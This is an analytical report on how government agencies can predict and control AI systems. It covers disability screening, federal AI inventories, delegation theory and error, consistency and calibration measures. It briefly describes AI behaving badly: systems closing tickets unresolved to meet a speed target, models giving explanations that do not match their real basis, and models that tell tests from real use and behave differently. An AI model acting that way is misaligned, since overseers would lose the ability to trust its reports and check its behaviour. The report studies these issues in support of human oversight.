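# Predictability and control of AI systems in government decision-making

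## How public agencies use AI, and what prediction and control mean

Public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a benefit, whom to investigate and what a regulation requires. Some agencies have begun to use systems that take actions themselves. An agency that hands part of a decision to software is still accountable for the outcome, so it needs some predictability and some control. Predictability is how well the agency can say in advance what a system will decide or do, and how often it will be wrong. Control is the ability to direct the system, notice when it goes wrong, stop it and undo what it did. Both may become harder to maintain as the capability gap widens, which is the difference between what a system can do on a task and what the responsible officials can do or check.

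### One disability claim

According to the Social Security Administration's *Quick Disability Determination Cases*, a claim for disability benefits in the United States goes first to a field office, which checks the applicant's finances and other non-medical requirements, and then to a state office, which makes the medical decision. If the state office denies the claim, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge, the agency's Appeals Council and finally a federal court.

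The agency receives about 2.2 million such claims a year. According to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), the wait for a first decision grew from 110 days in 2017 to 231 days in August 2024, and one person's medical records can exceed 1,000 pages. This workload helps explain why the agency wants to use software.

The first tool is a statistical model that scores each new application for signs that approval is highly likely and that medical evidence is easy to obtain. Staff process the selected claims first. The Social Security Administration (2024) bases the scores on application forms from millions of past applicants. It has used the model nationwide since February 2008 and can approve some of these claims in days, according to the Social Security Administration's *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)*. The model does not reject any applications, but an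 applicant it misses joins the ordinary queue, which held 1.2 million claims in July 2024.

Later in the process, some state examiners use a program called IMAGEN, which organises the medical file and highlights key evidence. If the claim reaches a judge, another program, Insight, compares the draft ruling with the agency's regulations and flags weaknesses and inconsistencies. The agency also told the academy's task force that it might use generative AI, which produces text, to help write decisions. In all these uses, an official still decides whether the applicant is disabled.

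Other agencies long ago automated both the decision and its execution. By 2002, a Dutch collection agency was turning speed camera photographs into fines and mailing them to drivers with no official involved.

### How common such uses are

US federal agencies must report their uses of AI to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2025 inventory, published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The inventory leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

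Analysts disagree about how fast the number of reported AI uses is growing. Government Executive put the increase from 2024 at 105%, with 56 agencies reporting. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put it at 69%, with 41 agencies. The two growth figures start from different 2024 totals. Government Executive used 1,757, while Brookings used about 2,130, judging by the shares it gives. Some of the growth also comes from better reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to new reporting requirements, with no major change in actual use (FedScoop, *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

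The list also includes uses that are not in operation. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 uses that agencies had deployed or piloted, about half the list, and FedScoop found that agencies had already retired roughly 9%. The uses closest to the disability example make up a small part of the list. Seventeen of the Social Security Administration's entries, about half of its total, support service delivery and benefits processing. Across government, agencies labelled 445 uses "high-impact", a legal category for systems that serve as the main basis for a consequential decision. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of them.

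The inventory probably understates adoption, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report common commercial products separately rather than list every instance, which would be impracticable. An OMB official, Eric Ueland, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. Even in the itemised lists, *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found 282 generative AI uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. None of these numbers measures the share of government decisions that AI affects, and a single entry could be a tool that three analysts tried for a month or a model that screens every disability claim in the country.

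### Five types of system

A count also doesn't distinguish between kinds of software. *Super intelligence at Social Security*, a page on the Social Security Administration's website, calls all the agency's AI "super intelligence" and reports that the agency has used it for more than 20 years. This broad label covers both systems that an official can read line by line and systems that nobody can read that way.

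*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) proposes five types of AI system. It places two systems in different types only when the technical difference between them changes what people can do, such as whether an auditor can inspect the logic or a citizen can contest the result.

In a **hand-coded** system, people write the rules. Several US states use such systems to determine eligibility for benefits, including Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS. An official with access to the code can trace a result back to the rule that produced it, and when these platforms failed, the cause was typically a wrongly coded rule. Even readable rules can have unexpected effects, because thousands of them may interact in too many ways for anyone to keep track of, and a rule that looks neutral can affect some groups more than others. Rystrøm and colleagues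 give the example of a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women who took maternity leave.

A **glass-box** system learns its rules from data, in a form that experts can read. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The method, logistic regression, gives each recorded factor a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability, so an auditor can look up which factors push a score higher. With hand-written rules, a person decides how much each factor counts. This system instead learns the weights from past records, so they reflect whatever unequal treatment those records contain.

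Even experts cannot usefully interpret what a **black-box** system has learned. Examples include deep neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Agencies accept this opacity because such systems perform better on messy material such as images and free text. Officials cannot check the rule itself, but they can test the system's behaviour by running cases through it, and they can produce approximate explanations after the fact. Being unable to check the rule makes it harder to show that a decision met the legal requirements, and harder for the person affected to challenge it. The agency usually still controls the training data and the development of the model.

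The same applies to a **general-purpose** system, a model that an outside company trains broadly and an agency adapts to its own tasks. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the main example. Officials can read their instructions to the model and its responses, but they generally cannot inspect its training data or design. They may be tempted to trust the company's published test scores instead of testing the model on their own cases. They can ask the model to explain its output, but even a convincing explanation may not match the actual basis for that output.

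An **agentic** system, or AI agent, pursues a goal over many steps and acts on other systems with little supervision. Estonia is upgrading Bürokratt, a government chatbot that began as hand-coded software, so that a language model can query the state's databases to handle a citizen's request. An official can examine one input and one output when a chatbot only answers questions. But an agent takes a chain of actions, each depending on the last, and checking the final result may come too late. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that agencies have to watch such systems while they run and be able to step in.

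Agents are a special case of general-purpose systems, which are a special case of black boxes, so agents combine the losses of predictability and control found in all three. The typology is imprecise at the edges, as its makers accept. For example, a regression with thousands of variables is a glass box that nobody can read in practice. The typology also shows how little some official descriptions disclose. The Social Security Administration describes its disability screening as using a "computer-based predictive model", which could mean either a glass box or a black box.

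### How discretion moved into software

Officials have always had some discretion, the room to choose between lawful outcomes. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traced how computers changed this discretion in the Dutch student grant system.

At first, officials knew many of the students and judged each case as they saw fit. They estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that he could pay for his own education. Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, first to store records and print decisions. But automating one step forces an organisation to standardise the steps before it, so officials had less and less room for judgement. By the early 1980s they did little more than press a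 button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that this process moved discretion to the system designers and legal staff, who had to settle what vague terms in the law meant before anyone could program them. Their choices then applied to every student. In one case, an administrative court later rejected the way the designers had translated the rules on travel expenses.

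The shift from individual officials to expert systems has considerable advantages. An expert system's decision isn't influenced by an official happening to see an applicant arrive by car, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose when such systems fully supported them. Human judgement can also vary greatly. The share of disability claims that US administrative law judges granted once ranged from 10% to 90%, depending on the judge. But courts, superiors and appeal procedures had developed around the individual official, and it was much less clear who checked the systems' designers.

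This account applies best to large offices whose governing law has an if/then form. Machine learning can also be used where the law does not take that form. Young, Bullock and Lecy, in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* (2019), coined "artificial discretion" for the use of AI to support or replace an official's judgement. Bullock and Young (2020), in *Risk Management in the AI Era*, rank tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Issuing a licence needs little discretion because the steps can be specified in advance. Placing a child in foster care needs more, and responding to an emergency needs a great deal. A programmer cannot write complete rules for foster placements, but a model can learn patterns from thousands of earlier placements.

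The Dutch designers chose their reading of the travel rules, and a court could tell them it was wrong. The developers of a learned model choose the data and the target, but training produces the rule the model applies, and there may be nobody who can give a reason for that rule. Young and colleagues expect artificial discretion to cut costs, handle more cases and improve quality on some tasks, but they have serious concerns about equity and manageability. Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, also worries about uniformity. She argues that such a system often resembles an indifferent front-line official, and that an agency relying on it can lose the mix of attitudes its human staff had.

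An official may be in charge of a decision without exercising discretion over it. Human review means an official checks a system's output before or after it takes effect. Bullock and Young point out that a tool meant only to advise can in effect replace the official if managers punish staff for departing from its recommendations. Officials may also defer without pressure because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

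### Predictability without control, and control without predictability

A system can be predictable even when the people who handle individual cases cannot control it. Automated speeding fines in the Netherlands are an example. A driver who exceeded the limit by 15 kilometres an hour got a fixed fine whatever the circumstances, so anyone could predict the outcome. Under the older procedure, a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the automated one, the law no longer allowed this, and the collection agency had no means of doing it. At first, its notices did not even include a telephone number. Parliament and the designers kept some control, because they could still change the rule for everyone.

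New York City's MyCity chatbot had the opposite problem. The city built it on outside companies' models to help business owners with local regulations and, according to Rystrøm and colleagues, launched it without enough testing on the subject. It wrongly suggested, among other things, that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. The chatbot only answered questions, and the city could restrict it or take it offline, but the city could not predict which answers would be wrong. More testing would at least have given an error rate, so predictability depends partly on how much work an agency puts in.

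An off switch is also only part of control, since it doesn't help the owner who has already docked the tips. Reversibility is whether an agency can take a task back from a system or undo what the system did. Contestability is whether a person affected by a decision can challenge it and have it changed. The Dutch driver could appeal to the public prosecutor, though few drivers did.

The capability gap affects both predictability and control. With the Dutch grants computer, the gap was mostly one of speed, since an official with the rulebook could recalculate any single award. An examiner could likewise read all 1,000 pages of a medical file to see what IMAGEN had missed, but could hardly do so for every claim in the queue. A model that has learned from millions of applications is harder to check, because no examiner can confirm one of its scores by looking at one file. The agency has to wait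 for outcomes and compare them with the scores across many cases. The gap also depends on the officials, so it can widen even without new software if an agency loses the staff who knew how to do the work.

Scholars of government have long studied a similar problem among people, in which a principal hands a task to a delegate who knows more about it.

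## Why a more capable system can be harder to control

### Delegation among people

Suppose an agency pays a doctor to examine applicants for disability benefits. The agency is the principal and the doctor is the delegate. The doctor knows how thorough each examination was, but the agency sees only her report. She may also have her own aims, such as finishing early. Principal-agent theory, which economists developed and political scientists adopted, studies cases like this, where the delegate knows more than the principal and wants something slightly different.

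The principal can protect itself, at a cost. The economists Jensen and Meckling analysed these costs in 1976, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their analysis to AI. The principal pays for monitoring, for example by sending some applicants to a second doctor. The delegate pays for "bonding", which means giving the principal grounds for trust, for example by keeping detailed notes. The doctor will still decide some cases differently from how the agency would have, and the resulting harm is called the residual loss.

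*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that an AI system's aims diverge from an agency's even though software has no self-interest, partly because nobody can write down the agency's objective completely. A system told to resolve tickets quickly may close them unresolved. It may also act on material that the agency never sees and would have rejected. When a system has more rights to act, officials review less, but the residual loss (the loss that remains despite monitoring) rises because more actions can go wrong.

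### The governor's dilemma

The problems so far arise mostly because the principal lacks information, and better information would reduce them. *The governor's dilemma* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem that can remain even when the principal is well informed. Every government relies on delegates because none can do everything alone. A competent delegate is hard to control because the government needs its contribution, which gives the delegate leverage. Tighter control reduces the risk that the delegate will pursue its own goals, but it also leaves the delegate less room to develop and use its skills, which risks bad policy.

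Abbott and colleagues say that this trade-off affects democracies, autocracies and private organisations. *The competence‐control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies* (Rittberger, 2024) applies the trade-off to the European Union, whose member governments regulate their common market through many intermediaries.

A later version of the theory, *Competence versus control* (2020), calls this a problem of power and treats it as more fundamental than the problem of information. One test that distinguishes them is whether full knowledge would solve the difficulty. It would have solved most of New York's difficulty with the MyCity chatbot. But a disability agency that knew exactly which claims its system got wrong would still depend on the system if it had let go the examiners who could process two million claims a year without it.

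A human delegate can exploit an agency's dependence by threatening to leave. A benefits model doesn't make threats, so this part of the theory better fits the company that supplies the model. But the agency has fewer options even if no one exploits its dependence.

An agency can also lose control of decisions that its officials still have the right to make. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems that propose the options managers choose from. Similarly, an examiner who read only the passages that IMAGEN highlights in a medical file would still formally make the disability decision, but the software would have selected the evidence.

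The other half of the dilemma, that control reduces competence, also applies to AI. An agency that insists on a glass-box model may have to accept worse results on some tasks. Requiring an official to approve every output takes time and can add errors.

### Where AI strains the standard model

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply principal-agent theory to AI, using six assumptions that Miller (2005) identified in the standard model. They conclude that all six apply, though their own discussion suggests that most fit AI only loosely.

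Two of the assumptions hold well. The first is that the delegate's actions affect outcomes for the principal, as those of a system that flags welfare fraud do. The second is that the principal can't observe the delegate's actions directly and so judges by results. This holds for a black-box system because, although an agency can log everything the system receives and produces, which it could hardly do with an official, the log won't explain the system's scores.

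Miller also assumed that delegates are self-interested and slack off without incentives. AI differs most from a person in this respect. Wuttke and colleagues reply that biased training data, errors in specifying the model and vague objectives can have a similar effect by pulling a model's outputs away from the principal's goals. But the usual remedy, rewards and penalties, doesn't carry over to AI. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, point out that bureaucracies depend on officials responding to these incentives, which they do because they care about their rank, their income and staying out of jail. A model has no such concerns, so the agency can only correct, restrict or replace it.

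The other three assumptions are mainly about the principal. It must be a single body that sets the terms of the delegation. Governments decide whether to adopt AI and for what purpose, but the company behind a general-purpose system trained it before any agency wrote an instruction. Both parties must know the rules of the game and act rationally within them, so that the principal can predict how the delegate will behave. Managers may understand a model's goal but not know what the model will do in a new situation. Finally, the principal needs enough bargaining power to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. An agency that depends on a supplier's standard product, or has lost the staff who knew the work, can't easily make one.

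*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that an AI delegate may keep learning after it has received its authority. A government agency could then be relying on a system that behaves differently from the one it approved.

Economists have also rarely studied a delegate who is more capable than the principal. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) cited the economic literature on delegation to reject AI researcher Paul Christiano's fear that people could lose control as AI delegates become more capable. For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) searched that literature, consulted specialists in contract theory, and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the delegate. Most models in this literature also assume that the principal knows every action the delegate could take and can enforce the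 contract, so they leave out cases where a government agency's AI system does something the agency didn't anticipate.

A commenter on Carlier and Davidson's post objected that real delegation is full of surprises, and that economists would have added them to their models if leaving them out mattered much. This is a fair point about ordinary surprises, but weak evidence about a capability gap wider than those between people. Carlier and Davidson also warn that results in this field depend heavily on each model's details. The theory is more useful for identifying where an agency could lose control than for predicting how much it will lose.

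### Assessability, dependency and contestability

Wuttke and colleagues group the risks of delegating to AI under three tensions. One is assessability, which is how well a principal can understand and evaluate how a system reaches its decisions. This is a problem of information, and it gets worse as models become more complex.

Depending on an AI system can reduce an agency's power over it. As an agency automates its work, it tends to lose the staff who used to do it. Reversing the automation then becomes expensive, even if the system performs badly or the public turns against it.

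Contestability involves both information and power. A claimant who can't learn why they were refused has little to argue against, and an appeal changes nothing if the official hearing it lacks the time or confidence to overrule the system. Wuttke and colleagues also apply contestability to the principal, because an agency that can't override or correct its delegate can't enforce its own standards.

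*The Challenge of AI Governance for Public Organizations* (Bullock, Huang and colleagues, 2022) raises a similar worry, drawing on older theories of organisation. The sociologist Max Weber described bureaucracy as a hierarchy that works by rules and delegation, and Herbert Simon studied how organisations cope with people's limited ability to process information. Bullock and colleagues list six challenges that AI poses to such organisations, including a smaller range of tasks for officials and a loss of managerial control. A supervisor can question a junior examiner about a claim and learn how the examiner thinks. If software takes over the examiner's work, the supervisor loses that source of knowledge. Bullock and colleagues add that Weber's and Simon's theories may become less relevant once people and machines share the work.

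An agency can lose control of an AI system even when the system performs well. Wuttke and colleagues describe a pattern they call "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency encourage an agency to use AI more widely while hiding the growing risk to control.

### Better outcomes with less control

In this hypothetical example, a system recommends decisions on 10,000 benefit claims and is wrong about 20% of them. An official reviews every recommendation and questions 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The official then decides the questioned claims personally, with 80% accuracy.

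The agency later buys a better system that is wrong about 5% of claims. The official comes to trust it and catches only 10% of its errors. Everything else about the official's work stays the same.

| Per 10,000 claims | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 2,000 | 500 |
| Wrong recommendations the official questions | 1,200 | 50 |
| Right recommendations the official questions | 400 | 475 |
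| Errors the official misses | 800 | 450 |
| Errors the official makes on questioned claims | 320 | 105 |
| Final errors | 1,120 (11.2%) | 555 (5.55%) |

The final error rate falls by about half, so claimants as a group are better off. But the official's review now does more harm than good. With the old system, the official corrected 960 wrong recommendations and overturned 80 right ones. With the new system, the official corrects 40 wrong ones and overturns 95 right ones, which leaves more errors than the 500 the system would have made without review.

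A short formula gives the point at which review stops helping. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the official catches, *f* the share of correct outputs that the official wrongly questions, and *a* the official's accuracy on questioned claims. Review reduces errors only if

*a* × *c* × *e* > (1 − *a*) × *f* × (1 − *e*).

The left side is the share of claims the official corrects, and the right side is the share the official spoils. A better system leaves the official fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil. To break even, the official had to catch 5% of the old system's errors but has to catch about 24% of the new system's. An official who still caught 60% of errors would bring the final error rate down to 3.55%.

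There are good reasons to expect an official to become less alert, though only experiments on human review can show by how much. A quarter of the official's challenges to the old system were mistaken. An official who stayed just as alert would find that about 61% of their challenges to the new system were mistaken, and might reasonably start to challenge it less often.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) gives an economic reason. In its model, an employee can make an effort to find the best option, but the effort matters less when an AI system has probably found a good one already. Effort therefore falls as the system improves, even if the employee has the final say, and it falls further if the system has it.

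In a simple version of the model, an employee shares all the employer's goals and, working alone, would find the best option every time. If the employer adds a system that finds the best option half the time and gives that system the final say, the employee puts in half as much effort. The system finds the best option in 50% of cases and the employee finds it in half of the rest, so the employer gets it only 75% of the time, compared with 100% without the system.

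This result depends on an employee who is perfect when working alone, and it disappears if the system is perfect. More generally, Athey and colleagues show that an employer may do better with a less reliable system if staff effort responds strongly enough to the system's quality. The employer may sometimes even gain from a system whose choices staff dislike, because staff then work harder to avoid relying on it. A public agency would probably struggle to defend choosing a less reliable system to the people whose claims that system got wrong.

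The loss of control in the benefits example would become harmful if the new system got worse, for instance because the law changed. Suppose its error rate rose to 20%, the same as the old system's, while the official still caught 10% of errors. The final error rate would be 19.2%, compared with 11.2% when the same official was more alert and used the old system.

An agency that looks only at final decisions may not notice that review has weakened, because the accuracy of those decisions reflects both the system's competence and the reviewer's diligence. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) recommends measuring a system's accuracy before anyone corrects it and using only that figure to decide how much authority the system should have. In the example, the system's own accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, while final accuracy rises from 88.8% to 94.45%. Review therefore added 8.8 percentage points before and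 now subtracts about half a point.

The agency could avoid 55 errors per 10,000 claims by dropping the review, but then nobody would be checking individual decisions if the system deteriorated. This is a small-scale example of the governor's dilemma, because the agency gives up some of the system's accuracy to keep its remaining control.

### Are officials any easier to control?

Some scholars think this line of argument holds AI to a standard that governments have never met. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that human decision-making is also opaque and fallible, and that the useful question is whether people or algorithms work better. In *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022), they list common weaknesses of officials, including fatigue, poor memory, racial bias and a habit of favouring evidence for what they already believe. Groups can make such errors worse,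 and officials can be as inconsistent with one another as the disability judges were.

They also cite estimates of what AI could achieve. One study calculated that machine learning could reduce the jailing of defendants before trial by up to 42% with no increase in crime. Another estimated that it could help environmental inspectors find up to 600% more violators of water pollution rules. These are projections, not results from agencies that had adopted the methods.

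The benefits example supports Coglianese and Lai on outcomes. If the official were as accurate on all claims as on the questioned ones, deciding them without any system would produce 2,000 errors. Both systems with review produce far fewer. Even if the new system's error rate rose to 20%, the result would be slightly better than the official working alone.

Their best argument about control is that an agency can correct one algorithm more easily than it can retrain a large staff. A repair to the new system would improve all 10,000 recommendations at once. But someone has to notice the fault first, and the agency often cannot repair a model that an outside company trained. A single system also repeats its mistake on every similar claim, whereas a hundred examiners make different mistakes. Those differences are unfair to applicants, but they may help colleagues notice when one examiner's decisions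 look odd.

*Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (Danzig, 2022) extends the comparison to whole institutions. Bureaucracies and markets also reduce complicated lives to a few standard inputs and produce results that nobody can fully trace. People accept this because they find the institutions useful. Danzig thinks opacity hardly matters to someone who uses such a system routinely. It matters more to an official who must combine the system's output with other considerations, and most to those who must oversee it.

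Danzig argues that the strongest argument for adding people to automated decisions is that people and machines are likely to do better together than either alone. In the example, this is true of the old system but not the new one. Danzig adds the condition that the people must understand the machine's strengths and weaknesses, and the official who stops looking for errors no longer meets that condition.

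The comparison with bureaucracies also suggests a way to keep control. Agencies supervise junior officials, audit their work, and widen or withdraw their authority based on experience, rather than certifying them once and leaving them alone. Danzig recommends the same for machines. In the example, an agency that regularly had experienced staff decide a random sample of claims from scratch could detect a rise in the system's error rate from 5% to 20%, even if the reviewing official noticed nothing. The agency would need to retain people who could decide those claims well.

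Administrative law offers a similar precedent. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) observes that the law already deals with delegates who know more than the legislature and have different preferences. It does so partly by limiting what a legislature may delegate.

But Danzig notes that the means of controlling bureaucracies and markets developed over centuries, often after disasters. The United States, for example, created its Securities and Exchange Commission after the stock market crash of 1929. He expects AI to spread faster and leave less time to adjust. Governments' eventual success in supervising officials and stock exchanges is therefore weak evidence that an agency can supervise an AI system it buys this year.

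Schmitz and Bryson argue that AI need not make government less accountable. When nobody can say who is responsible for a decision, they blame choices that people made about the technology and the institution. Software can keep complete, searchable records of how an office handled each case, so a well-designed system could make a bureaucracy easier to understand. To achieve this, they propose design steps that include making sure officials can verify that a system works correctly. But they accept that automation can weaken a bureaucracy if it removes too many staff or too much of the variety in their judgement.

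The agency in the example could learn from good records that the official questioned 1,600 of the old system's recommendations and only 525 of the new one's. Some of this decline is due to the new system making fewer errors, and an official who was as alert as before would have questioned 775. But the agency can't tell from the records alone how much of the decline comes from the better system and how much from the less attentive official. It also has to know how often the new system is wrong.

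## How far an agency can predict what a system will decide

An agency can estimate how often a system is wrong by testing it on past claims with known correct outcomes. That error rate doesn't show whether two people in the same position will get the same answer, or whether the errors will be spread over years or occur all at once. To judge those risks, the agency has to know what makes the system unpredictable, which depends on the type of system.

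### Where unpredictability comes from

| Source | Systems it mainly affects |
|---|---|
| Interacting rules | Hand-coded; glass-box with very many variables |
| Cases unlike the training data | Glass-box, black-box, general-purpose, agentic |
| Random variation between runs | General-purpose, agentic |
| Sensitivity to wording | General-purpose, agentic; black-box systems that read free text |
| Uneven ability across similar tasks | General-purpose, agentic |
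| Silent updates | General-purpose and agentic, when a supplier hosts the model |

A hand-coded system always gives the same output for the same input, so an agency can predict the result of any single case by running it. But it can't run every possible case, because just twenty yes/no conditions produce more than a million combinations. Staff test the combinations they think of, so an applicant with an unusual mix of part-time work, disability and shared custody may have one that nobody tested.

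A system that learns from data is most reliable on cases like the ones it learned from. The Social Security Administration's screening model learned from past applicants, so a new disease or a change in the law would bring in claims with no close precedent, and the model would still score them. A system can also perform poorly on rare cases that were in its data. Rystrøm and colleagues note that a glass-box model is limited in complexity, and the easiest way to make it accurate overall is often to fit the majority and neglect minority groups and complicated cases. A black-box model can fit those cases better, but officials can't read it to find out where it fails.

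Random variation between runs comes from how language models produce text. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. At zero, the software should always pick the most probable word, so the output should be repeatable. In practice the output often still varies, because computers round numbers as they add them, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Suppliers process many customers' requests together, and the order of the additions can depend on what else the server is handling. If two words are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one the software picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that word.

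Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested whether a model's output changes with the other requests it is processing. The model had to judge from public documents whether a blood glucose meter met a stated requirement. Suzuki, of the Tokyo company GFLOPS, ran a freely downloadable model on a single machine and sent it 70 such questions from eight senders at once. With software that makes the calculations independent of other requests, all 350 outputs were identical to the last character. Without it, the output varied on 58 of the 70 questions, and the conclusion varied on five. The repeatable version took 18% longer.

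So this kind of randomness is partly a choice about how to run a model. An agency with its own hardware could remove it, but one that rents a model usually can't. Of the 14 commercial services Suzuki tested, eight rejected a temperature of zero and four accepted the setting but, according to the supplier's documentation, ignored it.

A language model responds to the exact text it receives, so a change in wording can change its decision. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) examined whether judges could use language models to find the ordinary meaning of legal terms, and found that the answers were unstable when the prompt changed. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model may also reverse its own decision when that decision appears in the text it receives, as it easily could when a claimant asks an agency to reconsider.

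Uneven ability is harder for officials to anticipate because it conflicts with what they know about people. A supervisor can reasonably assume that an examiner who correctly summarises a difficult medical file can also put the dates in order. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of general-purpose systems "jagged". Leading systems answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in longer tasks. Many weaknesses of this sort have since disappeared in newer models, but an agency still can't infer from a system's success on one task that it will manage a closely related one.

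Finally, the system may change without the agency doing anything. Suzuki put each question to one of Google's models five times on each of two days. The model reached the same conclusion all five times within each day, but for one or two questions, depending on the service, its conclusion changed on the second day. The model's name stayed the same, and Suzuki couldn't tell whether the supplier had altered the model, the software or the hardware. A one-day validation test would have missed the change. Even researchers lose track of versions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used the "latest" version of a model in its main experiments and did not record which version answered. Suppliers' control over updates also affects how dependent an agency becomes on them.

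### What an agency should measure

The first measure is accuracy on the agency's own cases, though a small test gives only a rough figure. If a system gets 20 of 400 test claims wrong, its measured error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 7%. A test that finds no problem also doesn't rule one out. None of Suzuki's 70 questions produced a change of conclusion, but the true share of questions that would produce one could still have been as high as 4.2%.

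Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a trial may not carry over. Regular audits of live claims avoid this problem.

Consistency is whether the system gives the same answer when it gets the same case again. Suppose a system grants a borderline claim with probability 0.9 each time it runs. Two applicants with identical claims get different answers if the first succeeds and the second fails (0.9 × 0.1) or the other way round (0.1 × 0.9). The chance of this is 18%. In general, if *p* is the probability of a grant, the chance is

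2 × *p* × (1 − *p*),

which is 50% when *p* is one half and about 2% when *p* is 0.99.

An average across all claims can hide this inconsistency. If only 5% of claims are borderline in this way and the system always decides the rest identically, the overall chance that two identical applicants get different answers is 0.9%, but the unfairness falls entirely on the borderline group. Some evidence suggests that real systems behave like this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests a model that attaches a probability to each verdict. In one set of grading tasks, 2.9% of verdicts changed at least once over five runs, all on items with an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

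The agency could run each claim five times and take the majority answer. In the example, that would cut the chance of different answers from 18% to about 1.7%. It would not help an applicant whose claim the system wrongly refuses in most runs.

A model can give different answers when asked the same legal question repeatedly. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, summarised 500 US federal appeals in which the judges had split, changed the names, and asked three models which side should win, repeating each question 20 times at a temperature of zero. Claude 3.5 picked each side at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The questions with unstable answers mostly differed between models, and only 24 of the 500 were unstable for all three.

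Those models are now old, and the researchers deliberately chose hard cases. Suzuki's figures from October 2026, which cover current models and more routine work, show less variation, but still some. Each of the 14 services received the same 70 questions five times a day for two days, and 12 of the services changed at least one conclusion. The worst result on the first day was 18 changed conclusions, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna through Microsoft's Azure service. Lowering the amount of reasoning generally increased the number of changed conclusions, and raised Luna's from 18 to 43.

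Claude Opus 5.5 changed its conclusion on 11 questions and the passages it cited as evidence on 23. An official who reviews a conclusion by checking the quotations is therefore checking passages that the system might not have cited an hour earlier.

Consistency doesn't imply accuracy. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled 30 items in contracts 12 times each. It gave 25 of them the same label every time, but four of those 25 labels were wrong. An agency that measured only agreement between runs would have counted these four as successes.

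The third measure is calibration, which is whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system reports 80% confidence on 1,000 claims, about 800 of those decisions are correct. An agency that wants to send low-confidence claims to an examiner also needs the system's confidence to be higher on correct decisions than on wrong ones, which researchers call discrimination. A system that reports 90% confidence on every claim and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the agency choose which claims to check.

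Robustness, the fourth measure, is how well performance holds up when something changes that shouldn't matter, such as the phrasing of a question or the format of a date. One way to express it is to divide accuracy after the change by accuracy before it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured all of these for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two sets of tasks. GAIA involves looking things up on the web and working with files. τ-bench, which is closer to administrative work, simulates an airline's customer service desk where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Each agent did each task five times, and again with five rewordings of the instructions. The researchers also introduced faults into the software tools and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

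Accuracy rose a lot over those two years, but reliability improved only a little. Agents that could do a task often failed to do it every time, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem, so its behaviour varies more from run to run. If so, an agency that buys a more capable model shouldn't assume it will also be more predictable.

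The other results were mixed. Most agents handled broken tools and changed formats well, but some still did noticeably worse when an instruction was reworded. Calibration had clearly improved in recent models. Discrimination had improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. For legal interpretation, *Prompting from the bench* warned judges about models that were wrong a fifth of the time and gave no well-calibrated indication of when they were wrong.

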